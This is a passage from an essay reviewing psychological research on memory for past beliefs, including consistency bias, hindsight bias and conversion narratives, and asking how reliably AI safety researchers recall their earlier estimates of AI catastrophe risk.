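None of these surveys can show whether a different answer reflects a real change of attitude. Someone who said "Democrat" in 1972 and "independent" in 1976 may have changed, or may have been undecided both times and answered differently by chance. If she then says she never changed, she may be right. Zaller and Feldman note that answers from only two dates aren't enough to separate real changes from random fluctuation. They cite analyses of people interviewed three or five times, which suggest that almost all the instability in answers is random.

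Lowenthal and Loewenstein telephoned registered voters in Pennsylvania in August and October 1996, and 163 people completed both interviews. The voters rated their support for welfare reform, the importance of the environment, and the presidential candidates Bill Clinton and Bob Dole, all from 0 to 100. On each topic, roughly half the ratings moved by 10 points or more in two months, yet more than 70% of people said their rating hadn't changed. People who recalled a change were not significantly more likely to have changed their rating than people who didn't. In August the voters had also predicted whether their ratings would change. On the environment, these predictions were somewhat related to the actual changes, but the voters' recollections in October were not.

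Recall would look just as bad if the ratings had only varied randomly, because people can't remember a change of opinion that never happened. Lowenthal and Loewenstein concede that measurement error could contribute to the result or even explain it. They think most of the change was real, partly because it was large and partly because people with extreme ratings changed least. The second reason isn't decisive, since someone who always answers 0 or 100 has less room for random variation than someone near the middle.

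A third interview can help show whether someone's answer really changed. If it moves from 40 to 60 and is still near 60 at the third interview, a real change is more likely than if it returns to 40. *Measuring change and stability in personal culture using panel data* presents a statistical method for separating lasting changes from temporary ones and applies it to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, which re-interviewed Americans between 2006 and 2014. Researchers who study recall could use the same idea to avoid counting people as forgetful when their views had not really changed.

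The same caution applies when comparing AI risk estimates that one person gave on two different dates. A move from 10% to 20% may be ordinary week-to-week variation, but a move from 2% to 50% is much harder to explain that way.

### Three quarters of the way to the new belief

Wolfe and Williams changed people's beliefs with a text and included a comparison group, which makes their two experiments easier to interpret than the voter surveys. They chose to study beliefs about whether spanking is an effective way to discipline a child because undergraduates' views on it vary, few know the research, and most have no children, so they were unlikely to hold a firm view.

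At the start of a semester, students rated their belief that spanking is effective from 1 (complete disbelief) to 9 (complete belief), with 5 for unsure. Wolfe and Williams invited only those with fairly strong views (1 to 3 or 7 to 9). In the first experiment, 128 students came to the laboratory seven to eleven weeks later. Each was randomly assigned to read a one-sided article of nearly 2,000 words, presenting research that either agreed or disagreed with their belief. After some memory and comprehension tests, the students gave their current belief on a sheet of paper. The experimenter took the sheet away and handed them another, which asked them to circle the answer they had given at the beginning of the semester.

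A second experiment, with 117 students, repeated the procedure with a printed article that students could underline and annotate. Wolfe and Williams reversed the believers' scores to combine them with the disbelievers'. A low score therefore means a strong version of the student's initial view, and a higher score means a more moderate version or a move to the other side.

| Group | First answer (P) | After reading (C) | Recalled (R) | Change in belief (C − P) | Error in recall (R − P) |
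|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, opposing text | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 | 1.79 | 1.35 |
| Experiment 1, agreeing text | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Experiment 2, opposing text | 2.18 | 3.92 | 3.48 | 1.74 | 1.30 |
| Experiment 2, agreeing text | 2.33 | 2.65 | 2.75 | 0.32 | 0.42 |

In the first experiment, students who read an opposing text changed their answers by 1.79 points on average, and their recalled answers were an average of 1.35 points from the ones they had originally given. The weight of the present is therefore 1.35 / 1.79, or 0.75, which means that their memory of the old belief had moved three quarters of the way to the new one. The second experiment gives the same weight (1.30 / 1.74).

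Students who recognized more sentences from the article, or could list more of its evidence, recalled their first belief no more accurately than the others. The opposing text affected recall only by changing what students believed, and Wolfe and Williams found no sign that it confused the memory of students it didn't persuade. To check whether stating the current belief first had influenced recall, they reversed the order of the two questions for some people in a later study, and it made no difference.

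Part of the 0.75 comes from regression to the mean rather than memory error, because the students had to give an extreme answer to take part. People who give an extreme answer once tend to give a less extreme one the next time, even if their view hasn't changed, because chance helped to make the first answer extreme. Suppose a student usually thinks 3 but happened to say 2 at the screening. When asked again, she says 3. When asked what she said at the start of the semester, she also says 3, because that is what she usually thinks. Her answers make it look as if her belief moved by a point and her memory moved just as far, when in fact her belief stayed the same and she remembers it correctly, though she has forgotten the answer she gave.

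The students who read an agreeing text provide an estimate of this regression toward the middle. They were selected the same way, waited as long and answered the same questions, but nobody had argued against their view. In the first experiment, their current and recalled answers each moved 0.42 points toward the middle, as expected from regression.

If regression affected both groups equally, subtracting the control group's drift leaves the effect of the opposing text. In the first experiment, the text then accounts for 1.37 points of changed belief (1.79 − 0.42) and 0.93 points of recall error (1.35 − 0.42), a weight of 0.68. In the second, it accounts for 1.42 and 0.88 points, a weight of 0.62. Both weights are a little lower than 0.75 but still mean that the recalled belief was closer to the new belief than to the old one.

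The true weight may be even lower. The agreeing text gave students new reasons to hold their original view, which may have made their answers drift less. A third group that read an unrelated text would show how much people drift when nobody tries to influence them. Researchers could also ask for the belief twice before the experiment, select people by the first answer, and measure change from the second.

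Regression to the mean could affect AI safety researchers too, because people join the field partly out of worry. Someone whose estimate is usually around 15% may apply for a job in the month when it reaches 30%. A year later he says 15% and remembers always having said about 15%. A dated record from the month he joined would make it look as if he had calmed down and forgotten his alarm, when in fact the recorded estimate was unusually high for him.

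An average also doesn't show how the errors were spread among individuals. A weight of 0.75 could mean that every student remembered a belief three quarters of the way from their old belief to their current one. It could also mean that three quarters of the students repeated their current belief and the rest remembered correctly. In the second case, some people's recalled estimates would be entirely reliable, and it would be worth identifying those people.

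### People who argue about probabilities for a living

There are good reasons to expect AI safety researchers, who have spent years thinking about AI, to recall their past views better than students with no firm view on spanking. Many of them have stated their estimates aloud, defended them and acted on them, and Greenwald's review suggests that people remember what they produce themselves better than what they take in. They may also remember specific reasons for changing their minds, and on Ross's account, such memories stop people from assuming that their views never changed. A researcher who remembers being shaken by a particular model knows that his estimate was lower before it, but he may not know by how much and could exaggerate the change.

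Other differences make the task harder. The students in these experiments were recalling views they had held a few days or weeks earlier, before a single article, discussion or essay, whereas a researcher may be trying to recall an estimate made six years and several hundred papers ago. If new reasons make old ones harder to recall, the researcher has many more new reasons to set aside. An estimate of AI risk can also fall anywhere from 0 to 100%, while party identification has only a few familiar categories, and voters still forgot which one they had chosen.

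Interest in a subject seems to help recall only slightly. In Niemi and colleagues' main sample, at least 18.9% of people misremembered their earlier party identification, compared with at least 14% of those who followed politics most of the time. This difference may not reflect better memory, because nearly all the errors came from people whose identification had changed, and a group with fewer such people would tend to have a lower error rate. To test whether experts remember better, researchers would have to compare experts and non-experts whose views had changed by similar amounts.

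It is also unclear whether people remember a belief better or worse when it matters to them personally. Greenwald found evidence that people resist persuasion more when an issue is important to them and they have committed themselves to a position, so they should have fewer changes to remember. But when committed people do change, they may have more reason to see themselves as consistent. Goethals and Reckman chose an issue that was important to their students but didn't compare it with a less important one, so their experiment can't show whether importance affects memory. In 1980 Greenwald wrote that nobody had yet researched whether people are more likely to revise their memories when they are personally involved.

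Wolfe and Williams found that students who could list more of the evidence on both sides were no better at remembering what they used to think. This is the most discouraging finding for experts, because an AI safety researcher who can explain every step of an argument may still not know whether it raised her estimate from 10% or from 25%. But the tests covered only a single article, and years of professional forecasting might teach people more. A forecaster who has often checked old predictions against the record has at least had the chance to learn that her memory of them is unreliable.

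The size of the error depends on how far a person's estimate has moved. With a weight of 0.65 on the present belief, about the middle of the two corrected figures from Wolfe and Williams, someone who went from 10% to 30% would recall 23%. If experience cut the weight to 0.3, they would recall 16%. Someone who went from 28% to 30% would be off by less than a point and a half with either weight. The 0.65 comes from undergraduates rating a belief about spanking on a nine-point scale, so it gives reason to distrust a recalled p(doom) but not a formula for correcting it. A closer comparison is people's memories of how dangerous they once thought COVID-19 was.

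## Hindsight bias when the catastrophe has neither happened nor been ruled out

Anyone who now tries to remember how dangerous COVID-19 seemed in February 2020 knows how the pandemic went, and that knowledge can distort the memory. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, in which people who have learned an outcome remember having thought it more likely than they did. It differs from consistency bias, which requires only a changed opinion, not a known outcome. People who try to recall an old p(doom) don't know the outcome, because AI has neither caused a catastrophe nor become so safe that nobody expects one. Hindsight bias, the best-known error in remembered forecasts, may therefore have little effect on their memories.

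### Three things people claim afterwards

In *Hindsight Bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) divide the bias into three parts and sum up each in an everyday remark. Memory distortion ("I said it would happen") is misremembering one's own earlier forecast. Inevitability ("It had to happen") is a belief that events could hardly have gone otherwise. Foreseeability ("I knew it would happen") is a belief about one's own ability to predict events.

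Suppose an AI system passes an exam that a researcher had given it a 20% chance of passing. She may remember her estimate perfectly, but decide that the computing power involved made the result inevitable and feel foolish for not foreseeing it. A dated record of her estimate can prove her wrong only if she misremembers the number. A survey question about someone's original p(doom) tests only memory, so evidence that people see past events as inevitable or foreseeable is only indirectly relevant to the answers.

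Learning is also easy to mistake for bias. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, give the example of an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue balls, from which someone draws one ball at a time and puts it back. After two reds and two blues, the chance that the next ball is blue is 50%. If it is blue, the estimate for any draw from that urn should rise (to 57% if every mix was equally likely at the start). Someone who now says that blue was more likely than she had thought is reasoning correctly, but she would be showing hindsight bias if she remembered having said 57% before the draw.

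Researchers study hindsight bias with two main designs. In the memory design, people make a forecast, learn what happened and then try to recall the forecast. In the hypothetical design, one group learns how a story ended and another doesn't, and the informed group must answer as if it didn't know. Baruch Fischhoff used the second design in 1975 with historical, political and clinical cases. People who knew the ending judged it more probable, even when he told them to ignore it or to answer as someone who had never heard it would (Blank, Musch and Pohl, *Hindsight Bias*, 2007).

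Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's experiment have had mixed results. FORRT, an open-science group that tracks replications, lists one success with 890 people and two failures on its page *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*. The memory design more closely resembles the case of a researcher who had an original estimate, while the hypothetical design is closer to that of the engineer who joined in 2021 without an estimate and has to imagine what he would have said before he knew what he knows now.

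### Nixon's visits to Peking and Moscow

Fischhoff and Beyth ran the first memory experiment on students in Israel in 1972, when President Nixon was about to visit China. The students estimated the probability of 15 possible outcomes, including that Nixon would meet Mao at least once and that the United States would open a permanent mission in Peking without recognizing the government. Some students also judged 15 possible outcomes of Nixon's visit to the Soviet Union that May, such as an agreement on a joint space program.

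Nobody told the students they would have to remember their answers. Fischhoff and Beyth asked some of them two weeks later, and others several months later, to fill in the same probabilities again. They asked students who couldn't remember a probability to give the one they would have given on the eve of the trip. The students then marked whether they thought each event had happened.

For events they believed had happened, about three quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after several months. Only 57% tended to remember giving lower probabilities than they had for events they believed hadn't happened, which could easily be chance.

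Fischhoff and Beyth also fitted lines to the typical recalled forecast (R) for each original forecast (P), both in percent. The line was R = 54 + 0.37P for events that students thought had happened and R = 7 + 0.63P for the others.

| Original forecast | Recalled forecast if the event happened | Recalled forecast if it did not |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 58% | 13% |
| 50% | 73% | 39% |
| 90% | 87% | 64% |

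Part of the large apparent hindsight bias in the first row is probably regression to the mean, which also inflated the results of the experiments on spanking. The students were fairly good forecasters, so the events that happened were mostly ones they had thought likely. A student who carelessly gave one of them 10% would tend to recall a higher figure even without any hindsight bias. The counts of students are less vulnerable to this problem than the lines are.

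With all the events pooled, the line relating recalled forecasts (R) to original ones (P) was R = 9.4 + 0.87P, so a typical forecast of 50% was remembered as 53%. Memory looks almost accurate here because the errors for events that happened and events that didn't ran in opposite directions and largely cancelled out. A researcher who didn't know which events had happened would hardly have noticed a problem.

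Another 64 students had made no forecasts and said afterwards what they would have predicted. Their answers were compared with the typical forecasts of the students who had answered in advance, and leaned toward the known outcomes about as often as those students' recollections did. Fischhoff and Beyth found little evidence that stating a forecast protects people from the bias, though it does give researchers something to check the memory against.

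### What an average effect amounts to

Hundreds of studies have followed. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 of them and found an average effect of r = .17, which they called small. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 and found d = .39.

The two figures are in different units. The first, r = .17, is the correlation between knowing the outcome and the answers people give. Its square is about 0.03, so knowing the outcome accounts for roughly 3% of the variation in answers. The second, d = .39, is the difference between average answers, measured in standard deviations, a unit of how widely answers are spread. If forecasts have a standard deviation of 20 points, that difference is about 8 points. By the standard conversion for two groups of equal size, r = .17 corresponds to d = .35,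 so the two teams found effects of nearly the same size.

Whether eight points matter depends on what someone does with the recalled estimate. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham estimated that the bias would change nobody's decision under some conditions, but might change the decisions of as many as 7% to 27% of people under others. If an AI safety researcher's original estimate was 10%, adding eight points would nearly double it, and could make it look as if they were alarmed when they entered the field, when in fact their views were ordinary.

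Both teams also found that almanac questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, produce unusually large effects. Guilbault and colleagues found smaller effects for real events and case histories. AI forecasts concern real events, so the pooled averages may overstate the error to expect when people recall them.

### A damaged memory or a bad reconstruction

There are two main explanations of how an outcome affects the memory of a forecast. Fischhoff's early proposal was that people immediately absorb the outcome into what they know, which makes the older judgment hard to recover. The other explanation is that people who can't retrieve their forecast work it out again using the outcome, which need not have harmed the original memory.

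Fischhoff and Beyth described two ways this reconstruction can go wrong. Someone may try to return to her earlier state of mind and estimate the probability afresh, but fail to set aside what she has learned since. Or, much as in Ross's account, she may start from how likely the event seems now and adjust too little. Blank and colleagues think that memory damage and biased reconstruction both contribute, and that no single theory covers all the findings. According to Roese and Vohs, the bias comes less from failing to retrieve the old answer than from new information changing the knowledge people reason from.

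Hoffrage, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Hindsight bias*, turned this last idea into a model that predicts individual answers. It assumes that people choose between two options by checking clues in order of reliability and stopping at the first one that favors an option. For example, suppose a woman is asked which of two cities is larger. Her best clue would be which one has a major airport, but she doesn't know, so she moves on to the next clue and picks the capital. Then she learns that the other city is larger, and comes to assume that it has the airport. When she is later asked for her first answer, which she has forgotten, she goes through the clues again, stops at the airport and names that city instead of the capital.

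Under the model, people's recalled answers can stay the same or even move away from the truth, depending on which clues change. In two studies in the working-paper version, also called *Hindsight Bias*, the model accounted for 75% of the cases in which recalled answers had shifted in either direction. Helping people recall what they had known at the time reduced the bias, which is hard to explain if the outcome had simply erased the old judgment.

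### Experts on the Soviet Union

Students guessing at the results of a state visit have little practice and little at stake, but experts misremember their forecasts too. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years collecting forecasts from political and economic experts, who typically had a doctorate and about 12 years of experience. *Expert Political Judgment*, Jason Collins's summary of Tetlock's 2005 book, reports that many of them later claimed to have given higher probabilities to what happened than they had. *Everybody's an Expert*, Menand's *New Yorker* review of the book, describes this misremembering as routine.

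The figure usually quoted from this work comes from *Superforecasting*, by Tetlock and Dan Gardner, and concerns a single question. In 1988 Tetlock asked experts how likely the Soviet Communist Party was to lose its monopoly on power. In 1992–93, after the party had lost it, he asked them to recall their estimates. On average, they recalled figures 31 points too high. That is about four times the eight points calculated above, but the event was one of the most dramatic political surprises of the century, and experts who had thought it unlikely had plenty of room to err upward.

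These experts resemble AI safety researchers in some ways, since they had thought hard about a possible upheaval, put a number on it and tried to recall the number years later. But they knew that the upheaval had happened. If someone had asked them in 1990, when the Soviet Union still existed, their errors might have been much smaller, or might have leaned toward whatever they expected at the time.

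It is unclear whether experience protects people from hindsight bias. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found less bias among people who were familiar with the task, but Roese and Vohs note that Guilbault and colleagues found no such relation when they defined expertise more strictly. Tetlock's experts differed more by style of thinking. Those who explained most things with one big idea misremembered their forecasts more than those who drew on many smaller ideas. When events surprised them, the first group also revised their views by only about 19% of the amount probability theory required, compared with 59% for the second group. People have trouble learning from a failed forecast if they remember it as a success. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence describes something similar among intelligence analysts, who seldom look, or let themselves look, very surprised by events.

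### The outcome that nobody has learned

Hindsight bias occurs when learning an outcome changes how likely people remember thinking it was. Since joining the field, AI safety researchers have learned a great deal about how capable AI systems are, how companies behave and which safety methods work, but they have not learned whether the catastrophe that p(doom) refers to will happen. This weakens the case for blaming hindsight bias for faulty memories of p(doom).

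A few old risk estimates have a known outcome. Someone who put the chance of an AI catastrophe before 2026 at 5% now knows that none occurred, and she may remember having said 3%. The evidence for such an error is weak, however. Fischhoff and Beyth found little bias for events that hadn't happened, and less for very unlikely events than for middling ones, because a forecast of 5% can fall by only five points. Most p(doom) figures refer to this century or to no date at all, so their outcomes are still unknown. If the event is literal extinction, hindsight bias could occur only if it didn't happen, since no one would survive to recall the forecast.

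Recent experiments raise a more serious objection, that people may show hindsight bias without learning the outcome. In *Knowledge Updating in Real-World Estimation* (2023), Groß and colleagues asked people to estimate the populations of various countries and later to recall their estimates. In between, one group saw the true populations of those countries, another saw only the populations of other countries, and a third saw the same numbers as the first, labeled as movie budgets. *Hindsight bias in the absence of outcome knowledge* (Kreis, Pachur and Groß, 2021) presents the results for 292 people. Recalled estimates moved toward the truth in both groups that had learned about populations, including the one that saw only other countries' figures. The numbers labeled as movie budgets had no such effect.

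Kreis, Hermann and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight bias through knowledge updating*, found the same pattern when 300 people estimated the sugar in different foods. Participants who learned the sugar content of other foods misremembered their first estimates, while those who saw irrelevant numbers didn't. If learning about bread can change someone's memory of an estimate about yogurt, news about AI's abilities might change their memory of an estimate about its dangers.

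The comparison is limited because recalled estimates of a country's population can move toward the true figure, while nobody knows yet whether the catastrophe will happen. New information can affect a recalled p(doom) only by changing what the person now believes about the danger, so the recalled figure may rise for someone the news has frightened and fall for someone it has reassured. This effect is the pull of the present belief, which would already show up in the weight of the present, so counting it again as hindsight bias would be a mistake.

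Kreis (2025) notes in *On the Factors Shaping Numerical Real-World Estimation* that in both studies, people's recalled estimates shifted less than their estimates for new items. If participants had answered from their updated knowledge alone, the two should have shifted about equally. Something limited the shift in their recalled estimates, perhaps a trace of the original answer or an awareness that they had known less at the time.

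Another possible exception is someone who feels sure how things will end. *Is There Hindsight Bias Without Real Hindsight?* (von der Beck, Cress and Oeberst, 2019) reports that conjectures are enough to produce the bias. As Kreis describes the study, people showed it when new clues led them to revise their assumptions, even though they hadn't learned what had happened. A researcher who now puts catastrophe at 95% may look back as if it had already occurred, and one who considers the problem solved may look back as if it had been ruled out. Each would then remember their earlier estimate as closer to their current view than it was.

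### A milestone with a date

Many forecasts about AI's abilities, unlike forecasts of catastrophe, can now be checked. Suppose that at the start of 2021 a researcher gave a 20% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students, by the end of 2025. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. If she now remembers having said 35%, she has made the same kind of error as the students who recalled their forecasts about Nixon.

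The error makes her forecast look more accurate than it was. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, squares the gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs. Lower scores are better. Her real forecast of 20% scores (1 − 0.20)² = 0.64, and the 35% she remembers scores (1 − 0.35)² = 0.42.

It also changes when she remembers expecting AI to reach given abilities. If she thought the chance of success was the same every year, a 20% chance within five years implies even odds by about 2036, and a 35% chance implies even odds by about 2029. A 15-point error in recalling one forecast therefore moves her remembered date for even odds about seven years earlier.

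Fischhoff and Beyth found a clear hindsight bias only for events that students believed had happened, so people may misremember their AI forecasts more for milestones that AI has reached than for those it has missed. If so, they will remember giving the reached milestones higher odds than they did, without a matching error for the missed ones, and on balance will remember expecting faster progress than they did. Researchers can check this now because forecasting sites and expert surveys have kept dated predictions about AI's abilities for years.

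Researchers could also separate the effect of the outcome from the effect of a changed opinion by asking people to recall two probability forecasts that were originally about the same. One would be for a milestone that AI has since reached, and the other for a milestone still undecided. If someone now expects faster progress in general, both remembered probabilities should be higher than the originals. Any extra increase for the milestone that AI has reached would be evidence of hindsight bias.

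### Why the error in p(doom) can go either way

A remembered milestone affects a remembered p(doom) only if the person uses one to work out the other. A detail in Fischhoff and Beyth's study suggests how this might happen. None of the outcomes they asked about could have occurred if Nixon had cancelled the trips, which was a real possibility when the students made their forecasts. The students may have later forgotten that doubt and so remembered all the outcomes as likelier than they had seemed.

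AI catastrophe similarly depends on someone building sufficiently advanced AI. In 2021, many people doubted that this would happen soon, or at all. The researcher might have estimated a 50% chance that AI would surpass humans this century, and a 20% chance of catastrophe if it did. If she ignored the danger from weaker systems, her p(doom) would have been 0.50 × 0.20, or 10%. After watching AI pass milestone after milestone, she may misremember either the 50% or the 20%.

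| What she remembers | Chance that advanced AI arrives | Chance of catastrophe if it does | p(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts correctly | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Its arrival as likelier | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Its danger as smaller | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Both errors | 80% | 10% | 8% |

If she forgets only her doubts about progress, she recalls a p(doom) of 16%, which is too high. But perhaps she once thought that an AI able to win a mathematics medal would be dangerous in itself. Such systems have arrived without disaster, so she may now find it hard to believe that she was so worried about them. She would then recall a figure that is too low. If she makes both errors, they largely cancel, and she recalls 8%, which is close to her actual earlier estimate.

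Many people don't arrive at a p(doom) by multiplying probabilities, and someone who remembers her 10% doesn't need to work it out again. Others reconstruct their estimate from their memories of progress, and the result depends on what they thought that progress would mean for the risk. Researchers could therefore find in a survey that people remember expecting the olympiad result sooner than they actually had, and still not know whether to adjust their recalled risk estimates upward or downward.

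Remembered surprise makes the direction of the error even harder to predict. According to Roese and Vohs, surprising outcomes can increase hindsight bias, but only if people can make sense of them. Otherwise, they may go on remembering the shock. Fischhoff and Beyth suspected that something like this affected their students. Nixon's trips had produced less than many observers expected, and in some groups most students remembered giving events that didn't happen higher probabilities than they actually had. A researcher who remembers being shocked by the olympiad result may conclude that she can't have taken AI very seriously before it, and recall a p(doom) of 3% when she had said 10%.

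## Memories that exaggerate change

A researcher who once said 10%, now says 30%, and remembers saying 3% has made the opposite error from the students in the spanking experiments. She remembers her earlier estimate as further from her present view than it was, so she reports a rise of 27 points when the true rise was 20. The weight of the present is negative in her case, at (3 − 10) / (30 − 10) = −0.35. On Ross's account, people make this error when they overestimate how much they have changed and so place their earlier view too far from their current one.

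### How much change people assume

Call the change that a person assumes A. If she remembers nothing of her original estimate and relies on this method alone, her recalled estimate is her current one minus the assumed change, or R = C − A. Subtracting P from both sides gives the error in her memory:

R − P = (C − P) − A

The error in a recalled estimate is the true change minus the assumed change. A researcher whose estimate rose from 10% to 30% will recall 25% if she assumes it rose by 5 points, 3% if she assumes 27, and the correct 10% if she assumes 20.

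The same assumption can lead some people to understate how much their estimate changed and others to exaggerate it. Suppose everyone who completes an AI safety fellowship assumes it raised their estimate by ten points. A fellow who went from 10% to 30% will recall starting at 20%, which is only half the actual change. A fellow who said 30% all along will also recall starting at 20%, although their estimate never changed. If half the fellows are like the first and half are like the second, the average recalled estimate will be correct even though every fellow's memory is wrong.

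Real memories probably don't fit the formula exactly. The experiments on populations and sugar hinted that people keep some trace of their original answer, and any such trace would limit the error. But the formula does identify what matters, which is how much people think they have changed compared with how much they actually have.

### A study course that didn't work

In the best-known experiment on exaggerated change, Michael Conway and Michael Ross in 1984 randomly assigned students to a study skills course or its waiting list. Both groups rated their skills at the start and tried to recall those ratings after the course had ended. The course was ineffective, but taking it gave students a reason to think they had improved. According to *Change Bias*, a MindGlitch web page on this kind of error, they recalled their earlier skills as worse than they had reported at the time, while students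 on the waiting list recalled theirs accurately. Six months later, the students who had taken the course also overestimated their academic performance.

Comparing students who took the course with those on the waiting list rules out several simpler explanations. Students may sign up for help when they feel unusually bad about their work, which would distort any comparison with a later date, but that applies equally to both groups. Both groups also had the same time to forget. Because students were randomly assigned, taking the course must have caused the difference in recall. Response shift is a less likely explanation here than in Howard's then-test, because Conway and Ross asked students to recall the ratings they had originally given.

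In terms of the formula, students on the waiting list correctly assumed no change, so their recall was accurate. Students who took the study skills course assumed it had improved their skills, but the true change was about zero, so nearly all of the assumed improvement became error in their recall.

The experiment doesn't show why they assumed it. They may have inferred from an implicit theory of change that a course must have done something. They may also have wanted to believe that the time they gave up for it was well spent. Giving students an equally useless course that they had neither chosen nor worked at would help separate these explanations. If they still remembered their earlier skills as worse, the wish to justify their effort couldn't be the whole reason.

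Howard's students, by contrast, remembered their original ratings well, perhaps because their course on helping skills worked. Students who have really improved can believe they have without remembering their earlier skills as worse than they were. But nobody has compared the two experiments in a way that would settle whether this explains the difference.

Medical training provides a clearer exception. *Quality Assessment and Modulating Factors on Self-Regulatory Behavior in Peer-Assisted Medical Learning* describes five technical courses in which 335 participants rated their abilities before and after the course, then re-rated their starting ability. The two ratings of starting ability differed significantly in 23 of the 35 areas covered, and in 22 of those the later rating was higher. Participants may have found the material less foreign than they had feared. They were reassessing their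 starting ability rather than trying to remember their first rating, so the result doesn't directly contradict Conway and Ross. But it does show that taking a course doesn't always lead people to think less of their earlier abilities.

### Making the earlier self look worse

Anne Wilson and Michael Ross proposed a more general motive for exaggerating change. According to their theory of temporal self-appraisal, people keep a good opinion of themselves partly by criticizing who they used to be. They can comfortably criticize a distant past self because its faults no longer seem like their own. They tend to praise a recent past self, which is too close to criticize without embarrassment.

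*From chump to champ* (2001) presents six studies of this idea. Participants were more critical of their distant past selves than of their current ones. In the third study, they thought they had improved even though the ratings they had made at the time showed no improvement. They also thought they had improved more than their acquaintances and siblings had over the same period, which a general belief that people get better with age would not explain.

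People's ratings of their earlier selves depended more on how distant the past felt than on how much time had passed. In one experiment, students rated their current selves and their selves of two months earlier on 12 characteristics. Some read instructions that made the two months sound long ("Think all the way back"), while others read that it was the recent past. Only the students led to see it as long ago rated their earlier selves as worse. Wilson, in *How do people's perceptions of their former selves affect their current self-appraisals?*, also found that a poor past can make the present look better. People who remembered having little social success rated their current success more highly when that past felt distant. The effect disappeared when Wilson led people to think that social success was unimportant.

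Later results have weakened the theory. In *Change Over Time*, Lawson repeated the procedure with 80 students in 2005 and found no general tendency to criticize past selves, however distant they felt. The students did, however, rate their earlier selves lower on positive traits. The sample was small, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

A much larger project also tested a related claim, that people with high self-esteem are especially likely to feel that their failures are far in the past. FORRT's *It feels like yesterday* reports that this replication project, Many Labs 3, had more than 3,000 participants and found no reliable evidence that self-esteem made this difference. Participants who thought of their best grade did feel slightly closer to it than other participants felt to the past event they had in mind. People may therefore tend to feel close to their successes,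 but the link with self-esteem is doubtful.

The most serious objection is that people may remember their past selves as worse without any motive to flatter themselves. In *A Cognitive–Ecological Approach to Temporal Self-Appraisals*, Baldwin, Alves and Unkelbach (2024) assume that good qualities are common and much alike, while bad ones are rarer and more varied. People looking for ways they used to be different are therefore more likely to think of something bad, whether or not it flatters them. Six experiments with 1,796 people confirmed the model's predictions and gave no evidence of a motive to see oneself favorably across time.

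Baldwin and colleagues dispute why people judge their former selves harshly, but in their results, too, the past looks worst where it differs from the present. The two explanations suggest different remedies for someone recalling a p(doom). If vanity causes the error, an anonymous questionnaire won't remove it, because people also want to think well of themselves in private. If the search for differences causes it, asking "how have your views changed?" may lead people to exaggerate, while asking "what did you think in 2021?" would not. Nobody has tested either remedy on risk estimates. The experiments also concerned traits such as maturity and common sense, which are plainly good to have, whereas people would see a past p(doom) of 5% as a fault only if they now think it was too low.

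How people feel now can also determine whether they exaggerate improvement or decline. Prati and Senik, in *Feeling Good Is Feeling Better*, compared the current and remembered life satisfaction of more than 60,000 adults in the United States, France, Britain and Germany. Happy people overstated how much their lives had improved, as did the whole sample on average, while unhappy people overstated how much their lives had got worse. In an interview for the Association for Psychological Science's *Was I Happy Then?*, they described this as a confusion between "feeling happy and feeling better". A researcher who is very worried about AI could similarly mistake being worried for having become more worried, and remember being calmer than she was. This is only an analogy, but it could be checked wherever people have left dated estimates.

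### The stories converts tell

People who join a movement also learn how its members usually describe joining. Sociologists of religion noticed long ago that converts give similar accounts of their lives, which makes the accounts hard to use as evidence.

Snow and Machalek (1983), in *The Convert as a Social Type*, drew on the talk of converts to Nichiren Shoshu, a Japanese Buddhist movement that had spread to the United States, and argued that converts can be recognized more by how they speak and reason than by their beliefs or the institution they belong to. One sign is biographical reconstruction, in which converts retell their earlier lives in terms of their new beliefs. Years that seemed ordinary at the time become years of confusion, and a chance meeting becomes a turning point. In the Hare Krishna movement, monks rebuilt their life stories this drastically, while followers with looser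 ties did so only in part.

The story a group expects from its converts isn't always dramatic. James Beckford studied Jehovah's Witnesses in Britain in the 1970s and found that they tended to describe conversion as slow progress through study and reasoning, which is how their organization presents it. A sudden revelation would not have fit that account. In *Theorising conversion*, Warburg calls Beckford's conclusion a much-needed warning against trusting converts' accounts uncritically, and points out that hardly anyone documents a conversion while it is happening. Researchers therefore have to rely on converts' later accounts, despite the reasons to doubt them.

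In *The sociology of conversion narratives*, McKinnon asks how people's stories can explain why they converted if conversion gives them the terms in which they tell those stories. One example is *Becoming a World-Saver*, a classic article in which John Lofland and Rodney Stark set out the steps by which people came to join a small religious group, including a period of tension and a turning point. McKinnon considers how far sociologists have mistaken the parts that any story needs for stages of conversion. Almost any story about changing one's mind will have some trouble at the beginning and a turning point in the middle, even if the change was slow and had neither.

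Newcomers to AI safety hear many conversion stories, in which someone thought the danger was science fiction until a particular book, conversation or AI system changed their mind. A person whose own path was less clear may tell a similar story when asked how they came to the field, and later remember it as what happened.

A conventional story can still be true, however, and people may tell it because it describes what happened to most of them. Nearly everyone who learns to drive describes being nervous at first, and most of them were. Converts also choose what to emphasize, and someone who leaves out the dull years is being selective without saying anything false. Showing that a convert misremembers a fact requires a record from before the conversion, not just evidence that converts tell similar stories.

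The convention does make each story weaker evidence, and the more widely a group expects the story, the weaker the evidence becomes. Suppose that 60% of the people in a field dismissed the danger at first, and that all of them say so. If nobody else told that story, hearing it would prove that the person had been dismissive. But if half of the remaining 40% also tell it, then 80% of the field tells it, and hearing it raises the chance that a person was dismissive only from 60% to 75%.

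### Three people who used to be less worried

Some well-known people have said that they once took AI risk less seriously, and have said when. A few of these accounts can be compared with what they said at the time.

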